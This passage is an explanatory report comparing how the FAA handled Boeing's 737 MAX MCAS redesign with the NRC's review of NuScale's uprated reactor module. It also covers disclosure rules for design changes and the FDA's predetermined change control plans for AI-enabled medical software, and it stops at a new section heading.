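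The House committee's senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, said the inspector general's timeline showed the FAA had followed its certification process. They also said the FAA and Boeing needed to re-evaluate some of the assumptions behind their decisions, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*.

The inspector general's 2021 audit supports part of each account. According to AVweb, the audit concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model, and the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The finding that the FAA and Boeing followed the process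 therefore does little to show that the FAA had reviewed the final design.

### Would a new assessment have caught the flaw?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, which the regulations had never accounted for. The panel believed that FAA staff who understood this would probably have required an issue paper, and that the resulting analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

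A new safety assessment could have exposed the danger without a precise estimate of how quickly pilots react. Engineers would have needed to compare how far repeated MCAS activations could move the stabilizer with how much of that movement the elevators could counteract.

There is good reason to doubt that an ordinary reassessment would have gone that far. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Boeing thought pilots could counteract the stabilizer movement that MCAS caused in those four seconds. An FAA engineer using the same guidance might well have agreed.

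The panel found no studies supporting those times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and the guidance was for test pilots who know which fault is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer times, even for some events the pilots expected.

A reassessment could also have missed the risk of a faulty sensor. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, the review covers the change and the areas it affects. That could leave out the angle-of-attack sensors, which could affect MCAS but were not affected by it. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change".

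The US National Transportation Safety Board found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests evaluated how the other alarms from a faulty sensor would affect pilots' reactions. A reviewer who checked only those tests would have seen the stabilizer move unexpectedly, but not the shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings that accompanied it on the Lion Air flight.

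People who knew more than the FAA's certification engineers also failed to stop the design. Boeing's own engineers discussed false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation in June 2016 and decided that neither required a redesign. The FAA reviewed the system in detail in early 2019, after one fatal accident, but found no noncompliance in its February draft, and the MAX kept flying until March. That review is the closest thing to a test of what a better-informed FAA would have done, but it is imperfect because Boeing was already working on a software fix under the FAA's supervision.

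FAA managers could also have overruled engineers who objected, as they did in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable. FAA specialists thought that fragments from a failed engine could damage the cable, and an expert panel concluded in January 2017 that FAA management's proposed way of showing compliance did not meet the minimum level of safety. The managers accepted the design against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, by the House committee's count.

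Reviewers who still assumed a four-second reaction time and considered one activation at a time would probably have approved the redesigned MCAS. To catch the flaw, they would have had to question the reaction time, add up the movements from repeated activations, or simulate the failure with all its alarms. The FAA engineers had little chance to do any of this because they did not know MCAS had been redesigned.

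### The criminal cases against Boeing and Forkner

The prosecutions concerned what Boeing told the FAA group that evaluated pilot training, and did not directly address the missing safety assessment. In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

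Prosecutors charged Forkner separately in October 2021. Their case relied heavily on messages from November 2016, in which he told a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In January 2017, he asked the FAA to also remove MCAS from the table of differences between the MAX and the earlier 737. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four, all for wire fraud.

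The case against Boeing resumed in May 2024, when the Justice Department said the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. The department then reached a new agreement with Boeing that required no guilty plea, and it asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. He did so in November 2025, over the objections of victims' relatives.

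## What happened when NuScale raised the power of its reactor module?

NuScale raised the electrical output of its module from 50 to 77 megawatts, and the NRC reviewed the more powerful version as a separate application, which it approved in May 2025. NuScale had announced the change before the NRC certified the 50-megawatt design, so by the time of certification the company was already selling a different reactor. In the second review, the NRC concentrated on the changes but also had to resolve several problems left open by the first.

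### How the module cools itself

A NuScale module is a small pressurised-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the water around the core from boiling. One steel vessel holds the core and two steam generators. A second, the containment, encloses the first and sits mostly underwater in a large pool. The module has no coolant pumps because the water circulates without them. It rises as the core heats it, then passes its heat to the steam generator tubes, becomes denser and sinks back to the core.

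Two passive systems take over when normal cooling stops, according to NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*. The first circulates steam and water between the steam generators and heat exchangers in the pool. Either of its two separate trains can carry the full load. In the second, the emergency core cooling system, valves open between the reactor vessel and the containment. Steam escapes, condenses on the cold containment wall and flows back to the core as water. Together the two systems can cool the module for 72 hours without electricity or operator action.

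### Two increases before one certification

NuScale applied for certification of the 50-megawatt design in December 2016. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*. In 2018, during the review, NuScale raised the module's planned output to 60 megawatts.

NuScale raised the module's power to reduce the plant's cost per kilowatt. It expected the price of a 12-module plant to fall from $5,000 per kilowatt to about $4,300, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale Submits Standard Design Approval Application to NRC for Uprated SMR Design*. Those figures imply a total of $3.0 billion for 600 megawatts and $3.1 billion for 720, so the extra 120 megawatts would cost the customer only about $100 million.

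The NRC kept reviewing the 50-megawatt version. The agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards completed its work in July 2020 with a letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), and the NRC staff approved the design in September. Two months later, NuScale announced the increase to 77 megawatts. The NRC certified the 50-megawatt design in January 2023, according to World Nuclear News, or in July 2022, according to Power Magazine.

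The first planned customer, Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, would not have used the certified module. This group of local utilities wanted to build a NuScale plant in Idaho and originally planned 12 modules of 60 megawatts each, or 720 in total. It later reduced the plan to six modules of 77 megawatts and expected to apply for a licence in January 2024, before the NRC could have finished reviewing the 77-megawatt version. The partners cancelled the project in November 2023.

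Because NuScale left its 50-megawatt application unchanged, reviewers could finish their work on a fixed design, which then served as the baseline for measuring changes in the second review. NuScale completed its application for the 77-megawatt version on 1 January 2023.

### What more heat does to the design

Each module's electrical output rose from 50 to 77 megawatts, a factor of 1.54. Its heat output, which matters more for safety, rose from 160 to 250 megawatts, a factor of 1.56.

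A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. This decay heat starts at roughly 6.5% of full power and falls quickly over the following hours, so the smaller module starts with about 10 megawatts to remove and the larger one with about 16. Heat flows through a metal wall at a rate proportional to the wall's area and the temperature difference across it. With heat exchangers of the same size, the larger module would need a temperature difference about 56% greater to lose heat as fast as it produces it.

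More power also makes the water hotter in normal operation. In a loop without pumps, the driving force is roughly proportional to the temperature rise across the core, and the resistance is roughly proportional to the square of the flow. The temperature rise therefore grows with the square of the flow. Since the heat carried is the flow multiplied by the temperature rise, it grows with the cube:

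heat ∝ flow × temperature rise ∝ flow³

In an idealised estimate, 1.56 times the heat with the same geometry would increase the flow by only about 16% and the rise in water temperature by about 35%. A pumpless reactor therefore cannot move proportionally more water when its power goes up.

Hotter water needs higher pressure to stay liquid, so NuScale raised the normal operating pressure to 2,000 pounds per square inch, about 136 times atmospheric pressure. If a valve opens at that pressure, steam enters the containment with more force. This would also have reduced the containment's margin, so NuScale strengthened the containment and slowed the flow.

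The table compares NuScale's certified design, the US600, with the more powerful US460. The US600's power figures come from Nuclear Engineering International. Most of the other entries come from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025).

| | US600 | US460 |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat per module** | 160 MW | 250 MW |
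| **Electricity per module** | 50 MW | 77 MW |
| **Modules per plant** | Up to 12 | Up to 6 |
| **Electricity per plant** | 600 MW | 462 MW |
| **Lower reactor vessel** | Low-alloy steel | Austenitic stainless steel |
| **Upper containment** | Low-alloy steel | Martensitic stainless steel, which is stronger |
| **Emergency cooling valves** | No flow restrictors | Flow restrictors that slow the release of steam |
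| **Lines that carry coolant out for cleaning and back** | No flow restrictors | Flow restrictors that limit losses if a line breaks |
| **Boron in emergency cooling** | Boron already in the coolant | Extra boron in baskets, and more holes inside the vessel to mix it |
| **Explosive gas after an accident** | Monitoring through a line out of the containment | A device that removes oxygen inside the containment |

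NuScale also lowered the pool's water level so that the containment would lose heat at a rate closer to the decay heat. Heat production across a full plant fell from 1,920 to 1,500 megawatts because the new plant has half as many modules. The shared pool therefore has less total heat to absorb, but each module's own cooling systems have to remove more.

### Why the NRC held back part of the review

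NuScale asked the NRC to look at a draft of its application before submitting it. The NRC's *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report of the NuScale, Power, LLC Standard Design Approval* (2022) found that several chapters were incomplete or still described the old design. NuScale had also cut the text down to what it thought the NRC needed, and NRC staff warned that it might have removed information necessary for a safety finding.

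NuScale supplied a "roadmap" of its design changes, which helped the staff find mismatches. In the roadmap, NuScale moved some of the reactor building's floor and roof slabs into a lower earthquake category, but the draft application still listed the whole building in the highest one. The staff advised NuScale to look for similar errors elsewhere.

The formal application was also incomplete. In NRC's *Acceptance Review of the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application* (2023), dated 17 March, the staff declined to place it on the docket, the official record of an application under review. It lacked information on density wave oscillation, an instability in the steam generators. Water boils as it flows up through the tubes, and under some conditions the changing mixture of steam and water makes the flow surge back and forth. The surges can wear the tubes, which separate the reactor's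 radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine.

The NRC staff wanted the test results, a comparison of them with NuScale's computer models, and an analysis of how the surges would affect the safety systems. The missing information affected five chapters of the application and four supporting reports on methods of analysis. The NRC announced that it would begin work on most of the application in the meantime (NRC, 2023). NuScale accepted the risk that the NRC might still refuse the whole application.

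The staff listed 17 other subjects on which they needed more information before they could set a reliable schedule. They had dealt with some of these in the first review, but warned that the higher power and the design changes might have altered the safety margins.

NuScale sent its answers in July. The NRC docketed the application on 31 July 2023, seven months after its submission, and set a 24-month schedule. By then the staff had learned from discussions with NuScale that the design had changed further since the first review. In the NRC's *Acceptance for Docketing of the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application* (2023), the staff said they would cover those changes too and asked NuScale to answer questions about them within 30 days.

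### What the reviewers reused and what they checked again

The NRC staff and the advisory committee both did what the committee called a "delta" review, or a review of changes. The committee looked at the increase in power, the major design changes that supported it, and anything that affected how the module controls the chain reaction, removes decay heat or contains radioactive material. It also returned to the concerns it had raised in 2020. It held 70% fewer meetings with NuScale and the staff than in the first review, and wrote one letter instead of 28.

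The reviewers could reuse the basic arrangement of the module, the principle of passive cooling and much of NuScale's earlier analysis, but not all the calculations. NuScale submitted revised methods for analysing accidents with the application, and revised the method for loss-of-coolant accidents twice more before the review ended.

The staff also put more effort into reviewing equipment that was more important to safety. For equipment in the lowest category, they mainly checked that its failure would not disable something more important. This saves time if the equipment is in the right category. One of the first hard issues was that NuScale had classified a battery-backed power system as not safety-related but relied on it in the accident analyses.

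The staff called the subjects most likely to delay them "high impact technical issues". They began with five in March 2023 and added three in July. By August 2024, when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the control systems, it was hearing of ten such issues.

#### Steam generators

The steam generator instability predated the power increase, and the first certification had not resolved it. NuScale did not show that the module could avoid the harmful surges altogether, so operators will monitor the conditions that make surges more likely, keep the total time in those conditions below a fixed limit and inspect the tubes for wear. The advisory committee accepted this approach but expected further evidence from the startup and early operation of the first module, which has yet to be built.

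#### Boron and an accidental restart

Reactor water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction stopped. When that water boils during emergency cooling, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into nearly pure water. If enough of this water reached the core, the chain reaction could restart.

This problem had emerged late in the first review. After questions from the advisory committee, NuScale wrote an internal report on the problem's causes in February 2020. According to a reply by NRC management, a formal objection from within the NRC staff was that NuScale had still not evaluated some of the ways boron could become diluted. The 50-megawatt design needed an exemption from one of the NRC's general rules on reactor control.

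The 77-megawatt design did not need that exemption, because NuScale had added the boron baskets and mixing holes. The calculated margin against a restart was still small at its lowest point. NRC staff ran their own fluid simulations to check NuScale's calculations and concluded that the boron would mix well enough. The advisory committee agreed, but recommended that NuScale quantify the cautious assumptions in its analysis and that operators confirm the margin each time they refuel.

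#### New steels

Both vessels use steels with little or no record in this role. In 2022 the staff knew of no nuclear plant with a pressure vessel made of martensitic stainless steel, the new material for the upper containment. The NRC's rules on brittle fracture rest on data from low-alloy steels, so NuScale needed exemptions and a separate technical justification for the stainless steel in the lower reactor vessel. The committee considered that stainless steel a sound basis for the exemptions.

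#### Valves and overall risk

The emergency cooling valves were among the largest contributors to risk in the first design. In 2020 the committee accepted them, expecting NuScale to test them thoroughly. NuScale had completed those tests by the second review, and the committee dropped its remaining concerns about whether the valves would open.

The estimated frequency of core damage rose slightly in the new design, but the estimated frequency of a large radioactive release fell so far that the committee called it negligible. It fell mainly because of the new flow restrictors, which limit the water lost through a break outside the containment. These results do not isolate the effect of higher power, because NuScale also fixed older weaknesses in the same redesign.

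### Changes made during the review

NuScale kept changing the application after the NRC accepted it, submitting a first revision in October 2023 and a second in April 2025. Between the two, the staff ran a supplementary audit that NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents* lists as "Related to Changes Made to the Application and Requests for Additional Information". Tesfaye (2024), in *Audit Plan for the Staff Review of the NuScale Power, LLC*, describes the purpose more narrowly, as examining documents that supported the staff's confirmatory checks and NuScale's answers to formal questions.

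The audit ran from 18 September 2024 to 6 March 2025 and covered every part of the application. Staff read NuScale's internal calculations in an electronic reading room and sent back comments, and NuScale revised its answers. Anything the staff needed for a safety finding then had to go on the docket, so that the approval would not depend on a conversation or an internal document that later reviewers could not find. *Audit Summary for the U.S. Regulatory Commission Supplemental Audit During Phase A* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports that the staff resolved every item.

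A review of changes can still take a lot of work. At one point in an earlier, larger audit, NRC staff had made 1,119 requests for documents or explanations and resolved 807 of them.

The advisory committee's letter of 21 May 2025 cites the April revision, so its conclusions apply to the final application. The NRC issued the approval on 29 May.

### Was it still the same safety case?

NuScale Power (2023) described the higher-power module as having the same fundamental safety case that the NRC approved in 2020, and said this would make the second review efficient. The claim is fair as a description of how the module works, because it still cools itself without pumps, electricity or operators. The reviewers also saved a great deal of effort. But a safety case includes the evidence that the cooling is sufficient, and NuScale had to redo much of that for the new power, pressure and materials.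 NRC (2025) was more cautious, describing the new design as "based, in part," on the certified one.

Responding to the NRC's comments on the draft application, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a long-standing critic of NuScale, told Utility Dive there was "no evidence" that NuScale had yet fully evaluated the major safety effects of the power increase. He expected the gaps to cause a significant delay. NuScale replied that it had requested the early assessment itself, as it had in 2016, and would address the comments in the final application.

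Lyman was partly right. The application NuScale submitted weeks later lacked important evidence about the steam generators, and the NRC would not docket it for seven months. The review then finished two months early. Lyman was criticizing a draft, so his criticism is not evidence against the analysis NuScale eventually supplied.

NRC staff may also have disagreed among themselves at the end of the review. Sampson (2025), in *Final Safety Evaluation Report for the NuScale US460 Standard Plant Design*, told NuScale that the design met the applicable requirements. The letter's sign-off record includes a case number that appears to be from the NRC's non-concurrence process, which employees use to object formally, but the record does not give the subject of the case.

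### What the second review cost

The second review took 29 months from submission to approval, or 22 months from docketing. The first had taken about 42 months from acceptance to staff approval, and certification came more than two years after that.

The financial cost is harder to establish. The NRC said the second review came in under budget, but its announcement did not include the amount. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power’s Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025) puts the department's support for designing and licensing NuScale's plant at more than $575 million. That figure covers more than the second review and excludes what NuScale and its investors spent.

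On the 737 MAX, Boeing made a proportionally larger change to MCAS, and the FAA engineers responsible for checking the safety analysis did not know about it. NuScale declared its change in the application itself, and the NRC could stop the process when evidence was missing. The review took 29 months and cost NuScale an undisclosed sum in fees. It gave the NRC a fresh analysis of the parts that the extra power affected, and it gave NuScale an approval for the reactor it wanted to sell. The comparison is weak evidence of which company was more candid, because their incentives differed. NuScale could not license a 77-megawatt module without telling the regulator its power. Boeing could sell the MAX without drawing attention to MCAS, and expected to save on pilot training by doing so.

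## How do regulators keep a product tied to the design they reviewed?

Regulators set a reference design, classify later changes so that the important ones need approval, review those changes along with whatever they affect, and inspect the finished product against the approved design. US aviation and nuclear regulators do all four. The aviation controls were weakest in the years between a manufacturer's application and its certificate, when Boeing redesigned MCAS. Congress tried to fix this weakness in 2020 with section 105(a) of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. By mid-June 2026, the FAA had still not written the section's disclosure duty into its regulations.

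### Fixing a reference design

The FAA checks an aircraft against its type design, the drawings and specifications that define it. Engineers can keep changing the design until the FAA issues the type certificate, so the FAA has to establish the exact design whenever it wants to rely on a test result.

The FAA uses conformity inspections to keep an aircraft tied to the design it reviewed. The manufacturer first shows that the test aircraft's materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the drawings. Under section 21.33 of the FAA's rules, the manufacturer may not then change the aircraft before presenting it for an official test, unless the FAA agrees. Each official result therefore applies to a known configuration. If engineers change that configuration later, they have to show that the result still applies or run the test again.

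A conformity inspection compares an aircraft with its drawings, which may include changes that the safety assessment doesn't cover. An aircraft with the low-speed version of MCAS could pass, even though Boeing had left that version out of key certification documents.

The FAA can also decline to test a design that is still changing too much, as it did with the Boeing 777X, a larger successor to the 777. Boeing had been flying the 777X since January 2020 and wanted to move to type inspection authorization, the stage at which FAA pilots take part in the flights and the results count toward certification. The FAA refused in a May 2021 letter, which the Seattle Times reported that June. The agency considered the technical data too immature and had no preliminary safety assessment to review. It also cited flight control changes that Boeing was still proposing and a December 2020 test flight in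 which the aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots.

Boeing could continue its own test flights but could not collect official results for a design it expected to change. Certification flights began in July 2024. The refusal explains only part of that three-year wait, because the programme also had other technical problems. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency also set up an independent board of specialists for the 777X, whose possible tasks include looking for new features that could be catastrophic if they failed.

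The NRC locks in a certified reactor design more firmly, by writing it into a regulation. The certification has "finality", meaning that when a company applies to build the design, the NRC treats the safety questions it has already resolved as closed. It can impose a change on the certified design only for listed reasons, such as ensuring adequate protection of the public or correcting a failure to meet the rules that applied at certification.

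The certified design is divided into tiers. Tier 1 contains the most important features and commitments, and a company needs an exemption from the NRC to depart from it. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, much of which the company can change on its own authority if the change passes a test.

### Which changes need approval?

The FAA divides changes to an approved aircraft into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Certain manufacturers can approve minor changes before they send the FAA any supporting data. A major change needs the FAA's approval first.

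The manufacturer makes the initial classification, so it also decides how much the FAA sees. Under the FAA's draft policy statement, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, a manufacturer cannot approve a change as minor if it would materially alter the information that section 105(a) treats as critical to safety, because any such change affects airworthiness by definition. The draft gave FAA staff and manufacturers with delegated authority six months to update their procedures. The FAA completed the policy in late 2023, according to Broderick's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes*.

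The nuclear test looks at the safety analysis in more detail. The owner of an operating plant applies it under section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, and a company building a certified design uses a very similar version for Tier 2. The company asks eight questions about a proposed change:

- Would it more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis covers, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either? (These make up four of the eight.)
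- Could it cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis?
- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
- Would it replace a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies?

If every answer is no, the company can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC periodic summaries. If any answer is yes, it needs approval first.

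These questions would have been a better test of the March 2016 change to MCAS than the FAA's reasoning that high-speed cruise was the critical phase of flight. After the change, a false activation at low altitude could move the stabilizer about four times as far as before, which seems to count as a malfunction with a different result.

The nuclear test has a weakness, because the company answers the questions itself. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 and concluded under section 50.59 that most of the design differences needed no prior approval. A tube began to leak in January 2012, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The plant never produced power again, and Edison announced its closure in June 2013. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency had missed chances to spot weaknesses in Edison's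 evaluation. A full review might also have missed the cause, because the computer model behind the new design underestimated how fast the steam would flow past the tubes.

### How far does a review of changes reach?

A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules. Which rules apply depends on the size of the change. In 2000, the Department of Transportation issued a regulation that requires significant changes to meet the latest standards as far as practicable. It did so because manufacturers were designing fewer aircraft from scratch and modifying more old ones. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The most extensive changes require a new type certificate.

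Small changes can add up without any of them reaching these thresholds. If each of five successive versions has 10% more thrust than the last, the fifth has 61% more than the original. The result of a comparison therefore depends on which earlier version the reviewer chooses. The *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an FAA advisory group, recommends that the agency define a "reference type design" and compare the changed aircraft with it when deciding whether the aircraft needs a new certificate. The manufacturer would also have to account for all relevant earlier changes to the baseline aircraft when judging whether a new change is significant.

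The same committee wants engineers to use a standard method for finding the areas a design change affects, and to repeat it as the design develops. This could have helped with MCAS, but only if the search also covered parts that affect the change, such as the angle-of-attack sensors.

In the 2020 law, Congress also told the FAA to consider two more radical options, according to recommendations by IAWG, a working group of aviation authorities from several countries. One was a time limit after which nobody could amend an old type certificate. The other was to rule out amending an old certificate when a design has a new or revised flight control system. Both remain subjects for study, and the FAA has yet to adopt the committee's July 2026 recommendations.

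#### The AP1000 shield building

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor shows how far the effects of one design change can spread. Its shield building surrounds the steel containment, protects it from storms and flying debris, guides cooling air over its surface and holds up a large tank of emergency cooling water. In the design that the NRC certified in 2006, the building's cylindrical wall was ordinary reinforced concrete. Westinghouse applied to amend the certification in 2007 and later redesigned much of the wall to use factory-made modules of concrete between two steel plates, mainly so that the building could withstand the impact of a large airliner.

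Besides the impact, the NRC staff reviewed whether the new wall could carry the loads the building already had to bear, such as those from earthquakes and high winds. In October 2009, they told Westinghouse that it had not shown this. Westinghouse revised the design and tested sections of wall. John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, still formally objected that some of the wall's modules were brittle and could break suddenly instead of bending. Other staff accepted those modules because the expected loads in those parts of the wall were well below the modules' strength. The NRC approved the amended design in December 2011.

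The change went through more than four years of review, and Ma, a specialist, still disagreed with the outcome. But he was disputing the wall that the builders would use, and he had the test results. The FAA's certification engineers could not have disputed the MCAS redesign in the same way, because they did not know about it.

### Inspecting the finished product

Finally, regulators check that what the manufacturer builds matches the approved design. Under the U.S. Code, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues once it has confirmed that the aircraft matches the approved design and an inspection has shown that it is fit to fly safely.

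For a reactor, the NRC writes the checks into the licence before construction begins. Each check specifies a feature, the inspection, test or analysis that will verify it, and the result needed to pass. A pump might have to deliver a stated flow at a stated pressure. The company carries out the checks and reports the results, and NRC inspectors check a sample. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that every criterion has been met.

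The first AP1000s in the United States, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each had several hundred such criteria. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for unit 3's foundation differed from the approved design, and the owner had to get its licence amended before pouring the concrete. In 2021, inspectors found that workers had not kept some safety-related cables as far apart as the design required. The NRC allowed unit 3 to load fuel in August 2022.

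This kind of inspection could not have stopped the MAX. The dangerous version of MCAS was part of the type design the FAA had certified, so an aircraft with that software conformed to the design.

### Section 105(a) and the design that is still changing

Section 105(a) deals with the period before the type certificate. It directs the FAA to require disclosure from applicants for new or amended type certificates for airliners and other large aircraft, and from companies that already hold one. They must submit five kinds of "safety critical information":

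- how a system works and can fail, if it can operate a critical control or change the aircraft's path or speed without a command from the crew
- how the autopilot and automatic throttle work, can fail and show the crew what they are doing
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it
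- the system safety assessment for any system in the first two groups, or for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The company must then disclose any new information or change to the design or analysis that would materially alter what it submitted. The FAA must also set milestones for reassessing each system and deciding whether changes have made the system "novel or unusual". If so, the agency can write special conditions, which are extra rules for a feature that the existing standards were not written to cover.

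The FAA began with guidance. Its *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Submission of Outline of New and Changed Systems* (2023) proposed requiring applicants for amended certificates to outline new and changed systems at the start. That outline would be a natural place to ask whether MCAS was a new system or an addition to speed trim. The policy on major changes and a notice on disclosure followed in November 2023.

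In January 2024, the FAA proposed a binding rule that would require an applicant to submit safety-critical information within a year of applying or at least six months before it wanted its certificate, whichever came first (Federal Register, 2024). After that, the applicant would have to disclose any material change within three business days of discovering it. The information would have to go to the FAA itself, because a company can otherwise satisfy some requirements by giving documents to its own employees who hold delegated authority.

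The proposal defines "materially alter" broadly, to include anything that could affect the evidence that the aircraft meets a rule, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's decision about how much work to delegate. The FAA gives the example of a company that finds a mistake in its failure analysis and realises it had misstated the likelihood of a hazard. The company must report the mistake even though the aircraft has not changed.

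The rule was still unfinished in 2026. As of 16 June, eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the online text of the FAA's rules, included neither the proposed definition of safety critical information nor the new disclosure duty for certificate holders. Companies are instead working under an interim notice, the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, which the agency has renewed twice. The FAA's 2023 notice was set to expire on 19 November 2024, about four months before its 2025 notice replaced it. The 2025 notice ended on 17 March 2026, and the FAA issued the current version a week later.

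| | Status in mid-June 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 105(a), December 2020** | Law | Orders the FAA to require disclosure, but lets it choose the form and timing |
| **Policy on major changes, November 2023** | Adopted | Prevents manufacturers from approving a change as minor if it materially alters safety critical information |
| **Proposed rule, January 2024** | Not yet law | Would require disclosure to the FAA within three business days |
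| **Notice, March 2026** | Active, without the force of law | Asks applicants to disclose material changes promptly and update their information at agreed milestones |

### Would these rules have caught the March 2016 change?

MCAS fits four of the five categories. It moved the stabilizer without a command from the pilots, Boeing had rated its failure as hazardous, the MAX needed it to meet the handling rules, and it was part of systems that required safety assessments. The FAA's proposal names MCAS as an example of software that corrects a handling problem. MCAS does not fit the autopilot category because it worked in manual flight.

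Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, so the proposed rule would have required its first submission by January 2013. By then, Boeing had the simulator result in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to react.

Boeing's managers approved the low-speed redesign on Wednesday 30 March 2016. Under the three-day limit, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA by Monday 4 April at the latest. The FAA would then have had eleven months to study the change before certifying the aircraft, and would have known about it before delegating the two safety assessments to Boeing. Boeing also asked on 30 March to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The limit would not have prevented that request, but the FAA official who handled it could have learned of the redesign within days.

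The notice now in force has no fixed deadline. The FAA does not ask for speculative changes, since engineers later drop many of the ideas they try. Applicants should report a change once it is "more likely than not" that they will adopt it. The MCAS redesign reached that point no later than when managers approved it, and probably a little earlier, while engineers were preparing it for them, but only people inside Boeing could have said when.

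Boeing would also have had to decide whether the change was material. Its engineers could have argued in good faith that it was not; an FAA spokesman said in 2019 that the low-speed version had needed no new safety assessment. The broad definition of "material" makes that argument difficult. The redesign undermined an assumption that mattered for pilot training, that MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight, and it could have changed the FAA's decisions about delegation. Boeing would probably have had to disclose the wider speed range, the 2.5-degree limit and the removal of the G-force condition.

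It is less certain that Boeing would have disclosed the facts that made the redesign dangerous. It had rated an MCAS failure "hazardous" and could have fully complied with the rule by disclosing that rating. If the failure should have been rated "catastrophic", the permitted failure rate was a hundred times too high, because the guidance most applicants use requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. The ten-second simulator result should count as material because it challenged an assumption about how quickly pilots react. But Boeing's engineers had known about it for years without changing the rating, so they might have seen nothing new to report.

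Repeated activation raises a similar problem, since Boeing's engineers knew about it and saw no need for a redesign. A duty to disclose material information does little when the people who have the information have decided it is unimportant.

The 2020 reforms partly address this. Since September 2022, FAA policy has given employees with delegated authority a clear way to speak freely with FAA certification officials at any time, and their companies must investigate claims of interference. At least four such employees at Boeing handled the ten-second result, and any of them could now take it straight to the FAA if they recognised that it mattered.

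The FAA expects its proposed rule to cost companies very little because they already keep most of this information up to date. The rule's benefits may be limited for the same reason. Companies normally updated their certification plans in 2016 too, yet Boeing did not add the low-speed function to its plans. The House committee blamed the poor communication partly on the lack of any requirement to tell the FAA. A binding rule would create that requirement, with a deadline and a clear recipient, but the notice does not.

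### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software may want to update it every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes as part of its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

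A plan has three parts. Take a hypothetical program that marks suspicious spots on chest scans for a radiologist to examine:

1. **The changes.** The company plans to retrain the program so that it also works with two more brands of scanner.
2. **The protocol.** It will test each new version on 1,000 scans that it has kept out of the training data. The program must find at least 92% of the known tumours, with no more false alarms than before, on both the old and the new scanners. The protocol also covers how the company will collect data, retrain the program and tell users about the update.
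3. **The impact assessment.** Retraining might make the program worse on the old scanners, so the company explains how the tests would reveal this.

The company then retrains the program. If the new version finds 94% of the tumours and passes the other tests, the company can release it and record the results. If it finds 91%, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot use the plan to make the program diagnose cancer without a radiologist, because that would change the device's intended use.

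In effect, the FDA approves a test and a boundary before the new version exists. This saves time only when the company can predict what kind of change it will want. The FDA also has to get the test right in advance, since it might not review the new version before it is used on patients' scans. If the 1,000 test scans include few small tumours, the program could get worse at finding them and still pass.

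A plan of this kind would not have covered the MCAS redesign. Boeing did not foresee in 2012 that it would need MCAS at low speed, and any sensible limit on the original function would have excluded an increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

### Does change control delay safety improvements?

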